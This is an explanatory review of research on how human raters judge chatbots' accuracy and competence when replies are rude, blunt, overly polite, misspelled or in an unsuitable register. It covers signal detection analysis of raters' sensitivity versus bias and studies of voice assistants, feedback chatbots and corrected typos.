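# How human raters judge AI competence when responses break conventions of phrasing or politeness

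## What raters are asked to judge, and what counts as breaking a convention

Raters read an AI system's output and score it, and developers rely on these scores to compare models and train new ones. A rater may be a crowdworker, a subject expert, a study participant or an ordinary user who votes for one answer over another. Raters often have to judge whether an answer is correct or whether the system seems to know its subject. They also notice tone, spelling and word choice, any of which may affect the score for correctness.

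Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 2100 will be a leap year. The correct answer is no, and the chatbot can give it politely: "Good question! No, it won't be. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if 400 divides it." It can be rude: "Obviously not. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if 400 divides it. You could have looked that up." Or it can misspell: "No it wont be. A year endding in 00 is a leep year only if 400 devides it." If the rating form asks whether the answer is correct, all three deserve full marks. If it asks how good the answer is, a lower mark for the rude one is defensible, because rudeness is a fault and users mind it. The problem arises when the form asks about correctness and the rater judges overall quality instead.

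Studies in this area deal with four things and often conflate them. Actual accuracy depends only on the facts, such as whether 2100 is a leap year. Perceived accuracy is whether the rater believes the answer is correct. Perceived competence is how able or knowledgeable the rater thinks the system is, and it can fall even after a reply that the rater knows is right. Liking is whether the rater enjoyed the exchange and would want another.

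Social psychologists commonly use two scales to describe how people judge one another: warmth (how friendly and well-meaning someone seems) and competence (how able). Researchers now apply both to chatbots. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that ties warmth to satisfaction and emotional trust, and competence to trust in the system's performance. It also cites findings that a direct tone can come across as clear and efficient but less warm. A curt reply could therefore lower liking while leaving perceived competence unchanged or even raising it, which a question about satisfaction alone would not reveal.

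### Kinds of convention breach

A convention breach is a reply or request that departs from what people expect in politeness, wording, spelling, register or fit with the conversation. A substantive error is a fault in what the system says or does, such as a false claim, a missing step or a misread request.

The classic theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Agentic Large Language Models*, speakers constantly look after one another's face, the public self-image that each wants to keep. Face has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish to go unhindered. Many requests, criticisms and refusals inherently threaten face, so speakers soften them with polite wording. An AI system that asks for a date of birth therefore imposes on the user, even if the request is sensible and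 well put, whereas a plain reply to a question does not in itself threaten face.

Paul Grice's cooperative principle concerns how well a remark fits the conversation. It is the assumption that speakers are trying to communicate sensibly. Grice divided it into four maxims, which *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß et al., 2025) summarizes. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, quality is to say nothing you think is false or have no evidence for, relation is to be relevant, and manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. Grice also discussed politeness but did not include it among the maxims.

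Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal, casual or technical. Whether an answer breaches it depends on the reader, so a technical term is no breach in an answer to an engineer. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs its AI judge of fluency to ignore how formal or casual an answer sounds, and not to mark down appropriate technical language for being hard to follow. Spelling is simpler to judge because most raters will agree on the correct form.

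Each kind of breach can occur in the system's replies or in its requests. The invented examples below use the leap-year question for replies and a train-booking assistant for requests.

| Convention | Breach in a reply | Breach in a request |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Obviously not. You could have looked that up." | "Date of birth. Hurry up." |
| Quantity | The answer, then four paragraphs on Pope Gregory XIII | "Send me the details," without saying which |
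| Quality | "Yes, 2100 is a leap year." | "The railway needs your bank password," when it doesn't |
| Relation | "February is the shortest month." | "What is your shoe size?" |
| Manner | "It is not the case that 2100 fails to be a common year." | "Do you not want the earlier train cancelled, yes or no?" |
| Register | "nah, 2100's a dud lol," in a reply to a law firm | "Kindly furnish your natal date," in a casual chat |
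| Spelling | "2100 isnt a leep year." | "Plese enter you're date of brith." |

A reply that breaks Grice's maxim of quality is false or unfounded, which is an error of substance rather than of phrasing or politeness. Breaking the maxim of quantity can be either kind of error. The digression on Pope Gregory only wastes the reader's time, but a reply that leaves out a necessary step has a fault of substance. A researcher who varies "Gricean violations" as one block has therefore changed the content along with the form, and a lower score for competence would not be surprising.

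People also notice these breaches unevenly. Askari and colleagues based their test of small language models on a 1996 experiment by Surian and colleagues, in which eight children with a mean age of six to seven heard two puppets answer the same question and had to pick the one who said something silly or funny. The children caught every false or irrelevant answer and 93% of the impolite ones, but only 58% of the answers that said too little, where guessing would give 50%. With only eight children, these percentages deserve little weight. The instruction is more informative, because it applies the same label to a puppet who claims to live on the moon and to one who says "I hate it" when asked about a dress, which may well be the honest answer. A rating form with a single box for quality also fails to separate false answers from impolite ones.

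Raters from different places can also disagree about whether the same sentence breaks a convention, because they don't all share the same conventions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work on *taarof*, a Persian ritual of offers and refusals in which the fitting reply is often the opposite of the direct one. A standard metric scored 84.5% of a model's responses as polite, but only 41.7% followed Persian custom.

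### Why raters might hold a machine to human norms

The best-known explanation for why people might take offence at a chatbot comes from the "computers are social actors" work of Clifford Nass and colleagues from 1994. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise it, people tend to apply human social rules to computers even when they know that no person is there. On this view, a rude reply lowers people's opinion of a machine roughly as much as it would lower their opinion of a human adviser.

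According to expectancy violation theory, people notice when the other party in an exchange departs from what they expect, and this affects their judgement. Derner and colleagues list expectancy-based models among the reasons why style matters, and they cite evidence that users can find a friendly, informal style unsuitable in a strongly goal-directed task. A courteous, chatty reply can therefore break a convention if the user only wanted a timetable.

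The two accounts can make different predictions. Most people probably expect a computer to spell correctly. If so, expectancy violation predicts that a typing error will lower a machine's ratings more than a person's, while a plain transfer of human norms predicts about the same penalty for both.

Neither account explains why a rater who dislikes the tone would also doubt the facts. The usual proposed explanation is the halo effect, in which a general impression, good or bad, influences ratings of separate qualities. On this account, the rude leap-year answer annoys the rater, who then marks it down for politeness, helpfulness and correctness alike. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends independent scores for readability, relevance, faithfulness to the content and support, with the model's identity hidden from human raters where feasible. Separate scores let a researcher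 look for a halo effect but don't prevent one, because the rater's general impression can still influence each score.

A more charitable explanation of the same pattern is that raters who cannot check an answer may infer from its spelling mistakes that it also contains factual ones. That inference is sound if misspelled answers really do contain more factual errors. Giving raters an easy way to check the facts should help to separate the two explanations. Once they have looked up the rule about 400, they no longer need the spelling as evidence of whether the date is right, so if they still penalize the misspelled answer, that looks more like a halo effect.

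### Four study designs

In the simplest design, participants read or hear scripted messages and rate them. The researcher writes matched pairs of messages that have the same content and differ only in the feature being tested. If participants are randomly assigned a version and the ratings differ by more than chance, the feature is the cause. But participants have no real use for the answers, see only a few exchanges, and often can't check the content. And if every message is correct, the study may show that rudeness lowers perceived accuracy, but not whether it makes raters worse at spotting real errors.

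Live conversations restore some of the stakes. Derner and colleagues asked participants to find an embassy on a city map with the help of NAVI, a ChatGPT-based chatbot that came in a friendly and a direct version, while a control group followed written instructions instead. Both versions revealed the same route step by step, so the researchers could compare success at the task as well as opinions of the chatbot. However, the two versions' replies were not matched pairs, because a language model writes new replies each time. The friendly NAVI also repeated instructions when participants seemed confused and added remarks about landmarks. If one group finds the embassy more often, the difference could be due to the tone or the repetition.

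Another design has raters mark the errors in a set of answers, then compares their marks with those of experts. Unlike ratings of competence or satisfaction, this lets researchers compare perceived accuracy with the best available estimate of actual accuracy for each answer. An annotation study at the AI company Cohere used this design to find that raters mark out-of-context answers as less factual. However, the experts read the same rude or clumsy text and may react to it too. Researchers can reduce that risk by giving the experts a neutral version of each answer, though this takes extra work.

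Votes supply by far the most judgments. On some public sites a user types a question, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. Researchers can then use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much length, layout and tone each contribute to a model's wins. Adjusting for these features is known as style control. Voters ask their own questions and have some interest in the answers, but they don't give reasons for their votes. Someone who picks the friendlier answer may have thought it more correct or just nicer, and usually nobody has established which answer was correct. Tone is also correlated with other qualities. If models that write warmly also reason better, the regression can fail to separate the two effects, and it can adjust only for features that someone has measured.

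### Telling a harsher rater from a less accurate one

Suppose raters flag more errors in blunt answers than in polite ones. They may have become harsher, flagging answers on slighter grounds, or less accurate, meaning worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out a version in which each item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind, and the observer says yes when that amount passes a threshold. For a rater, the evidence is how wrong an answer seems, and saying yes means flagging an error.

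Two proportions go into the calculation. The hit rate H is the share of wrong answers that raters flag, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct answers that they flag by mistake. With z as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d', is sensitivity, or how far apart wrong and correct answers lie in the rater's perception, measured in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the rater cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. It is positive for raters who are reluctant to flag answers and negative for those who flag them readily.

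In this example with invented numbers, raters see 100 wrong and 100 correct answers in polite form, then the same content in blunt form. The last row shows a different possible outcome, in which the bluntness distracts them.

| Invented case | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite form | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Blunt form, harsher raters | 90 | 20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
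| Blunt form, less accurate raters | 70 | 17 | 1.48 | +0.21 |

For the polite form, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 2.12 and c is +0.22. For the harsher raters, the two values are 1.28 and −0.84, so d' is unchanged and the threshold moves to −0.22. These raters are just as accurate, judging 170 of the 200 answers correctly in either form. They catch ten more errors but also make ten more false accusations. The distracted raters are less accurate, with 153 correct, although their threshold has hardly moved.

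Either half of this table would be misleading on its own. A researcher who used only correct answers would see raters wrongly flag twice as many of them and might conclude that bluntness makes raters' judgement worse, while one who used only wrong answers would see raters catch more errors and would conclude that it makes their judgement better. A company that only counted flags would report an error rate of 55% for the blunt system and 45% for the polite one, although both are wrong 50% of the time.

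Researchers have run this kind of analysis on real people judging images rather than tone. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised telling AI-generated pictures from real ones on a set with 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to call everything fake. Their sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their response bias (c) shifted by a statistically insignificant −0.12 (p = 0.230), so most of the gain seems to reflect better discrimination.

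AI systems that act as raters raise a similar problem. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varies the tone of the instructions to such judges, from rude to deferential, and treats the effect as a change in how severely they grade. It measures agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which can change when a judge becomes more lenient, even if the judge still ranks everything in the same order. A lower kappa therefore does not prove that the judge has become worse at distinguishing relevant results from irrelevant ones.

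Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is independent of the threshold only if the evidence for both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread, and that researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no flags. They can test it with graded ratings, for instance on a scale from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong", because each step on the scale serves as a separate threshold.

We also can't tell from a shift in c whether a rater has become stricter or sees the answers differently. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers who judged lines as long or short under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails at the ends make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The observers kept a fixed threshold of 6 cm, and only the apparent length of the lines changed,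 by 13% either way. The illusion still changed c but not d'. Similarly, a c of −0.22 is equally consistent with a rater who needs less evidence to flag a blunt answer as wrong and one to whom blunt answers look more wrong. Correct answers get wrongly flagged in both cases, but the remedy may differ. Clearer instructions might correct the first rater's threshold, while the second rater may need the answers rewritten in neutral wording before rating them.

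## Rude voice assistants and blunt feedback chatbots

Voice assistants such as Siri gave researchers an early way to test whether rudeness makes a machine seem less accurate. In *Student evaluations of a (rude) spoken dialogue system*, Jucks, Linnemann and Brummernhenrich (2018) built a voice system that answered typical questions from university freshmen in either polite or rude wording. Fifty-eight young adults rated the individual answers and the system as a whole. They rated the rude answers as less appropriate and less pleasant, and the rude system as less accurate. Rudeness also affected some aspects of the system's perceived trustworthiness. *Just Like a Human?*, a later review of the research by Plagge and Jucks (2025), identifies benevolence as one of them.

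*Socializing Siri. Politeness in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Brummernhenrich, Linnemann and Jucks, 2016), a conference abstract from two years earlier, gives a different impression. The study also had 58 participants, described as high school students, and they too rated polite or rude answers about university life. They found the polite system more likable, trustworthy and appropriate, but politeness did not affect their ratings of the system's expertise or conversational skill.

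The two publications probably describe the same experiment, because they have the same authors, number of participants and task, and high school students about to start university could also be described as young adults. If there were two experiments, their results differ no more than those of two small experiments often do.

If there was only one, the participants thought the rude system less accurate but no less expert. These judgments are compatible because "accurate" can mean precise or suited to the question, as well as true. Suppose a freshman asks where to get a library card and is told, "At the library, obviously." The answer is true, but a rater might call it inaccurate because it leaves out which desk to go to. Averaging may also have contributed. If participants rated accuracy for each answer but expertise only once, the average accuracy score would contain less random noise, making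 an effect of the same size easier to detect.

People who have not yet started university have few ways to check answers about it, so they may have taken the rude tone as a sign of carelessness with the facts. That would produce the same ratings as a halo effect. A lower average accuracy score also does not show that rudeness made anyone worse at spotting errors.

Jucks and colleagues wrote the system's answers themselves, at a time when commercial assistants also relied heavily on prepared phrases. The technology is now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still relevant to how people react to wording.

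### How much 58 participants can show

Small samples are an obvious possible explanation for mixed results. The table below shows the chance that an experiment with 29 people hearing the polite version and 29 hearing the rude one finds a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, depending on the true size of the difference. The last column shows the chance with 142 people per version, as in a study with 284 participants. Differences are in standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, a difference of 0.5 is 0.6 points.

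| True difference | 29 people per version | 142 people per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 85% | over 99% |

With 29 people per version, an experiment would miss a difference of half a standard deviation slightly more often than it found it. Even if both groups gave exactly the same average rating for expertise, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.53 to +0.53. Such a result would rule out a very large effect of rudeness on perceived expertise, but not a moderate one. (If every participant heard both versions, the experiment was probably more sensitive than this, because each person then serves as their own comparison.)

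A significant result for accuracy but not for expertise also doesn't show that rudeness affects accuracy ratings more. If, for example, the rude system scored 0.55 standard deviations lower on accuracy and 0.40 lower on expertise, with 29 people per version, the p-values would be about 0.04 and 0.13. A summary would report an effect on accuracy and none on expertise, although the two effects differ by only 0.15 standard deviations.

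Small studies with many scales can also find effects that don't exist. The two abstracts mention at least seven ratings: accuracy, appropriateness, pleasantness, likability, trust, expertise and conversational skill. If rudeness affected none of them and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 30%. Ratings from the same people tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that figure. Chance is also a poor explanation for the social ratings, which changed as predicted. The accuracy result is more surprising and comes from a single small experiment, so it most needs replication.

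### Blunt feedback from a chatbot or a teacher

In a larger 2025 study from the same university, *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks gave 284 university students a written dialogue in which a student receives feedback. The feedback came from either a chatbot or a human teacher and was worded either politely or directly. Each participant read one of the four combinations and rated the feedback giver on epistemic trustworthiness, which consists of expertise, integrity and benevolence. Participants also rated agency (roughly, the ability and drive to pursue goals) and communion (close to warmth), two basic dimensions psychologists use to describe how people see one another.

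Polite feedback givers scored higher on benevolence and communion, while direct ones scored higher on agency. Agency is the dimension closest to competence, so this is some evidence against the idea that bluntness makes a chatbot look incompetent. But psychologists often divide agency into competence and assertiveness, and a teacher who writes "Cut the introduction" probably seems assertive whether or not the advice is good. The study measured expertise separately, but its summary gives no result for it, so it is unclear whether direct feedback looked more knowledgeable or only more forceful.

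Polite criticism often uses hedges such as "perhaps" and "might", which soften it but also make the speaker sound less sure. "You might perhaps want to check the second figure" is more polite than "The second figure is wrong", but also less certain. A reader who sees more agency in the blunt version may be responding to its certainty rather than its bluntness. To separate the two, researchers would need a version that is both polite and certain, such as "Thanks for sending this. The second figure is wrong."

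Brummernhenrich and colleagues also included a human teacher, which let them examine whether politeness makes the same difference to a chatbot's ratings as to a person's. They conclude that students treat chatbots much as they treat human partners, with some caveats. For example, the chatbot scored lower on benevolence than the teacher, which they had not expected.

However, even with 284 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in how politeness affects ratings of chatbots and teachers. Measuring that difference means subtracting one effect from another, with only about 71 people in each of the four groups, so the margin of error is twice as wide as for the overall effect of politeness. If directness lowered a chatbot's ratings by half a standard deviation more than a teacher's, a study of this size would have about a 56% chance of detecting it.

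The participants were also reading feedback on somebody else's work. People who receive blunt feedback on their own essays may attribute less agency to the chatbot, or be more inclined to think it misread the essay. The bystander's view is still useful for rating AI systems, because paid raters often score conversations they took no part in.

### Rude wording and direct wording

The voice assistant was rude, while the feedback chatbot was merely direct. Direct wording leaves out softeners, and rude wording adds an attack on the listener. For example, a polite comment might be "It might be worth adding a source to your second paragraph." A direct comment identifies the same fault by saying "Your second paragraph needs a source", and a rude one adds "as any ten-year-old could tell you."

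When researchers compare polite with rude wording, they change two things at once, because they remove the softeners and add an insult. If the rude system scores lower, either change could be responsible. Comparing polite with direct wording changes only the softeners, provided the rest of the message stays the same.

The situation also matters. Feedback has to point out faults, so it threatens the student's face however the teacher phrases it, and readers can see a reason for bluntness. A freshman who asks about library cards has done nothing that calls for criticism, so rudeness looks gratuitous, and raters may take it as a sign that the system has misjudged the situation.

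Research on human experts and tutors suggests that people judge blunt ones less favorably. In *I need to be explicit*, Jucks, Päuler-Kuppinger and Brummernhenrich (2016) showed college students an online forum thread in which an expert corrected a layperson's misconceptions. The expert was either frank, or polite and indirect, or frank with a remark that frankness was necessary. Students rated the expert's credibility and likability, among other things, and evaluated the polite expert most positively. The remark did not help, so a chatbot that opens with "I'll be blunt" may gain little by it.

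Tutors have more reason to be blunt, since correcting people is part of their job, but readers still preferred softened wording. In *He shouldn’t have put it that way!*, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2016) had 123 people read an exchange between an online tutor and a learner, rate the tutor, and suggest other ways of putting the face-threatening remarks. They concluded that tutors benefit from softening such remarks. In *A matter of politeness?*, Linnemann, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2014) varied the politeness of passages from real chat tutoring. They expected blunt messages to be easier to understand, but the versions differed in only two aspects of comprehensibility, conciseness and how stimulating the text was, and readers found the polite version more stimulating.

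| Study | Who was speaking | Wording compared | Result closest to competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brummernhenrich and colleagues, 2016 | Voice assistant | Polite, rude | No difference in expertise |
| Jucks and colleagues, 2018 | Voice assistant, probably the same experiment | Polite, rude | Rude system judged less accurate |
| Brummernhenrich and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbot or teacher | Polite, direct | Direct speaker higher on agency |
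| Jucks and colleagues, 2016 | Human forum expert | Polite, direct, direct with a warning | Polite expert rated best overall; scales included credibility |

The scales differ, which may explain why the result for the forum expert seems to contradict the agency result for the chatbot and the teacher. Credibility usually combines expertise with honesty and goodwill, so a blunt expert can lose credibility because readers doubt his goodwill, even if they think he knows as much as the polite one. Similarly, the 2016 conference abstract lists "trustworthy" among the qualities that politeness improved, while expertise did not change.

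Small samples could explain why the voice-assistant study found no effect on expertise. They don't explain well why direct speakers were rated higher in agency, because that difference is in the opposite direction and comes from the largest of these studies. The distinction between rudeness and directness explains it better, since a rude speaker can seem careless or hostile while a direct one seems decisive. But the two chatbot studies differ in much more than wording, because one used spoken answers, the other used written feedback, and they asked different questions. An experiment could settle the matter by showing a few hundred people polite, direct and rude versions of the same messages, including some wrong answers, and asking about accuracy, expertise and assertiveness separately.

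Older research on first impressions gives some reason to expect people to judge rude and direct speech differently. Plagge and Jucks recount that Solomon Asch found in 1946 that describing a person as "warm" or "cold" strongly changed people's overall impression, while words such as "polite" had much less effect. If people judge chatbots the same way, a blunt reply should lower accuracy ratings only a little, as long as the chatbot doesn't also seem cold. An insulting reply does seem cold, so it could lower other ratings too.

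Plagge and Jucks also tested whether a description could make a chatbot seem warm before it had answered anything. They gave 307 students a description that either did or did not suggest a kind personality and used either humanlike or technical language. The suggestion of kindness raised perceived warmth and benevolence, but the humanlike language made no difference. Raters who know which company's model they are scoring may likewise start with an impression of it, and so judge a curt reply more kindly from one model than from another.

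### What newer studies of polite and direct chatbots add

Direct language can even be more fitting when a machine has to refuse. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) examines how robots should respond in morally charged situations, such as when a user makes an inappropriate request. People considered direct, formal language more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal language. They expected robots to adjust their politeness, but not to copy human habits exactly. The direct language was also more formal, so part of the preference may be for formality.

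Politeness can also backfire. *Polite But Boring?* cites earlier work in which people found a polite exercise robot friendly but sometimes disingenuous, and exercised harder with an impolite one. In *Exploring how Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, some users of mental health chatbots experienced politeness as caring and supportive, but it could also seem condescending, overly apologetic or untrustworthy, so a softer tone won't necessarily protect a chatbot's ratings.

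*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compared three ways for a chatbot to correct a user's plans. The 158 participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, pressed a prepared button to tell the chatbot what they intended to do, and received advice against it. The direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one suggested an alternative. In the third version, called "verbal leakage" in the paper, the chatbot let slip its disapproval, stumbled over its words and then corrected itself with a gentler suggestion.

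Participants found the polite chatbot the most persuasive, and it made them feel the least angry and the least restricted in their freedom. But they also found it unsurprising, and some said it bored them. The stumbling chatbot was less persuasive than the polite one but more persuasive than the direct one. It irritated people, but they also found it funnier, more engaging and more human.

This third version helps separate rudeness from directness. In one message, the chatbot accuses the user of planning to skip the healthy options, which is arguably ruder than a plain instruction to eat vegetables. Yet this stumbling chatbot persuaded people more than the direct one did, which suggests that the insult wasn't all that mattered. It may have done better because it took the remark back and ended with a suggestion rather than a command. The direct version used commands throughout, and "You should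 not buy a new larger television" restricts the listener in a way that a direct factual answer doesn't. The study is therefore better evidence about bossy advice than about blunt answers to questions.

The messages also differed in content. In one pair of examples, the direct chatbot tells the user to replace a hosepipe with a watering can and gives no reason. The polite chatbot recommends public transport or a bicycle and adds that this would reduce the user's carbon footprint. Some of the polite chatbot's advantage may come from giving reasons. Persuasion also differs from perceived competence, since someone can believe a chatbot's advice is right and still not follow it.

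Most users of current language models will encounter too much softening more often than insults. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, examined how models and people give feedback on performances such as a piano recital. Each performance had a true quality of zero to three hearts, and the speaker's goal was to be informative, kind or both. In one experiment, the speaker chose from eight phrases, such as "was bad" or "wasn't terrible". The larger models often made choices similar to people's, and GPT-4o matched them best, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. But when the goal was only to inform and the performance was poor, people often chose "was bad", while models sometimes chose softer phrases.

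In a further experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all now well behind the best available) wrote responses freely. Another 156 people then compared pairs of responses and chose the model's over the human's in 66% of trials, so evaluators did not penalize the models' style overall. The preference was strongest, at 72%, when the goal was to be informative, and weakest, at about 58%, when the speaker had no stated goal.

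To be polite, the models relied heavily on hedging and not imposing, even in situations where people would pay a compliment or show interest. Zhao and Hawkins warn that users could take this distance for coldness or insincerity. A rater could give such a reply a low score for warmth even if it contains no insults or errors.

Zhao and Hawkins also tested whether the wording still conveyed how good the performance was. Evaluators saw one response written for the true number of hearts and another written for a different number. They preferred the matching response in about 71% of trials when people had written both, and in about 76% when models had. In this task, at least, readers could still tell a good review from a bad one despite the models' politeness.

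## Typing errors, slang and dialect in a chatbot's messages

If a misspelled word lowers a chatbot's ratings, raters probably take it as a sign of carelessness or ignorance, since it doesn't insult the user. Slang and dialect can leave the same impression, although a sentence in dialect may contain no mistakes.

### Typing errors that stay in the text

In an experiment by Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), participants put prepared questions to a "chatbot" that a researcher operated, and some of them received replies with typing errors. The errors made the chatbot seem less human. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they also made it seem less socially attractive and less intelligent. Intelligence is close to competence, so this is some evidence that typos lower perceived competence, but it doesn't show whether participants doubted the answers.

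Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, tested typos in a customer service chatbot's messages. Their 228 participants, with a mean age of about 25, booked an e-bike by chatting in German with one of four versions of the chatbot. Two versions had a human-like design that introduced itself as Laura, used emoticons and paused before replying, while the other two were plain. One version of each design made typing errors, which the researchers modeled on those of human typists, such as "Heloo" or "dat" for "date".

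Typos lowered perceived humanness by about 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.007). The study had no separate scale for competence or accuracy, but its humanness scale included items on whether the chatbot seemed competent and conscientious. A participant who found the chatbot human but sloppy would therefore have given it a lower humanness score, so the drop may partly reflect lower perceived competence.

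The researchers also measured service quality, with questions about reliability, speed, politeness, knowledge and appearance. They report no significant effect of typos, but this result is fragile. Their test appears to compare everyone who saw typos with everyone who didn't, and slightly more of the people who saw typos had the human-like design (60 of 110, against 59 of 118). That design raised service quality ratings by about one standard deviation, so this imbalance hid part of the typos' effect. Among people who saw the same design, the published averages show a drop of about 0.28 standard deviations with typos (p ≈ 0.04), which is weak evidence that typos lower perceived service quality.

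Some participants blamed typing errors on the people who made the chatbot. They called the errors "a sign of unprofessionalism" and told the developer to improve its language skills. A low score for a chatbot that makes spelling mistakes may therefore partly reflect what raters think of the company that released it.

### The same errors in a human's text

People penalize human writers for typos too. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured the penalty by asking 100 adults in the UK to read nine short posts about multiple sclerosis, written in the style of a health forum. Participants rated each post on a slider from "completely untrustworthy" to "completely trustworthy", which the researchers recorded as 0 to 100. Each post had versions with no, two or five misspellings, and each participant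 saw a mixture.

Two misspellings lowered trust in a post by 5.9 points and five lowered it by 13.6, or nearly three points each. Differences in content produced a gap of 28.6 points between the most and least trusted posts, so five misspellings in no more than 100 words had almost half as large an effect.

The slider measured trust in the text, which the instructions defined as being prepared to act on it. Trust is closer to perceived accuracy than humanness is, although participants did not rate accuracy or the writer's competence separately. The researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer, such as whether multiple sclerosis is preventable. In a follow-up with 30 people, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar as a reason for their ratings, while only 20% mentioned prior knowledge. With little other evidence, participants had some reason to treat spelling as a clue to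 accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether spelling misled them.

The size of the penalty also depends on the reader. Witchel and colleagues cite a study of recruiters in which five spelling errors in an application hurt the applicant about as much as having far less relevant experience. Ten errors did no more harm than five, and recruiters who were poor spellers were more forgiving. Raters' own spelling ability could therefore affect how they score a chatbot that makes spelling errors.

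### Typing errors that the chatbot corrects

People often correct a typo in a chat by sending the right word with an asterisk. Bluvstein and colleagues tested how this affects opinions of a customer service agent or research assistant in experiments with 3,399 participants in total. In some, an agent called Angela typed "helo" for "help" and then sent "*help". The table compares seven-point ratings of agents who corrected their typos with ratings of agents who made none.

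| Experiment | Participants | Humanness: corrected typo, no typo | Helpfulness: corrected typo, no typo | Competence: corrected typo, no typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: live chat with a scripted chatbot | 385 | 3.99, 3.27 | 4.91, 4.70 (not significant) | 5.24, 5.12 (not significant) |
| 1B: live chat with a person | 190 | 4.31, 3.58 | Not measured | 5.10, 4.87 (not significant) |
| 1C: screenshot of a greeting | 301 | 5.15, 2.73 | 5.12, 4.02 | Not measured |
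| 2: live chat with a scripted chatbot | 518 | 4.07, 3.45 | Not measured | Not measured |
| 3: greeting that appeared line by line | 386 | 4.49, 3.15 | 4.59, 4.10 | No significant difference |

Experiment 2 also included an agent that left the same typos uncorrected. It scored 3.50 for humanness, about the same as the agent that made none, so the gain came from the correction. A correction such as "*help" shows that the writer reread the message, noticed the mistake and cared enough to fix it. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that people associate this kind of self-awareness with humans rather than machines. In experiment 3, when participants knew that the agent was a chatbot, the effect was smaller but still present (3.25 against 2.53).

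Many participants overlooked the uncorrected typos. When asked afterwards what typo the agent had made, 66 of the 173 who had seen an uncorrected typo could not identify it, compared with 23 of the 156 who had seen a correction. Excluding these participants did not change the humanness results. Still, an experiment with one or two uncorrected typos may underestimate how much a noticed typo matters, because raters who miss a typo can't take it into account.

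A more human agent isn't necessarily a more competent one. The competence ratings in the table come from a separate scale, which averaged how confident, competent, independent and intelligent the agent seemed. Corrected typos did not lower these ratings. In experiment 1A, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.14 to +0.38 points. Witchel and colleagues found a penalty for two uncorrected typos equivalent to about 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, and the interval excludes a loss that large.

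Bluvstein and colleagues report in their appendix that participants in experiment 3 rated the agent who corrected a typo as much more careless and error-prone (3.84 against 2.21). Yet participants' ratings of the agent's competence did not change. They seem to have treated the typo as a slip of the fingers, which reveals little about what someone knows.

The agents also did very little that participants could judge. Angela mostly asked questions about their lives, and the agents in experiments 1C and 3 only sent a greeting. Participants never rated the accuracy of the agents' statements, because there were hardly any. The higher helpfulness ratings reflect expectations about help that participants hadn't received. If the agents had given medical advice, participants might have worried more about the agents' carelessness.

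People expect typos to count against an agent, even when the agent corrects them. In a pilot study, 403 participants imagined customer service agents and predicted much less interest in one who made and corrected typos (3.80, against 5.76 for one who made none). Only 18% could think of a situation in which they would prefer an agent who made typos. The pilot described an agent who made several typos, while the live agents in the experiments made only two, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the difference between them is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how they would react to a fault they haven't seen.

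A chatbot can also seem more intelligent when it edits its messages as it types, even if the edits fix no errors. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built three agents on ChatGPT that differed only in how their text appeared on the screen. One typed quickly and steadily, one hesitated, and one hesitated and edited its text as it went. Participants preferred the self-editing agent in a preliminary experiment, and some took its editing as a sign of intelligence and of an ability to correct errors. They found the agent that only hesitated "dumb" and "robotic". But the software chose its edits at random, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, so participants had no good reason to think it had checked anything.

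### Register in a tourist assistant

A message can be spelled correctly and still use wording that doesn't fit the situation. *Chatbots language design* (2021) compared answers written by human tourist assistants with versions rewritten in a register less likely to suit the conversation. Participants judged which version was more appropriate, which was more credible and which gave the better user experience.

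*Why should we care about register?* (2021), a later paper by the same group, reports that register mattered more for all three judgments than participants' individual preferences or habits did. This suggests that unsuitable register is a fairly general problem, not just a matter of some people liking formal answers. Credibility overlaps with perceived competence, but participants did not judge whether each answer was correct.

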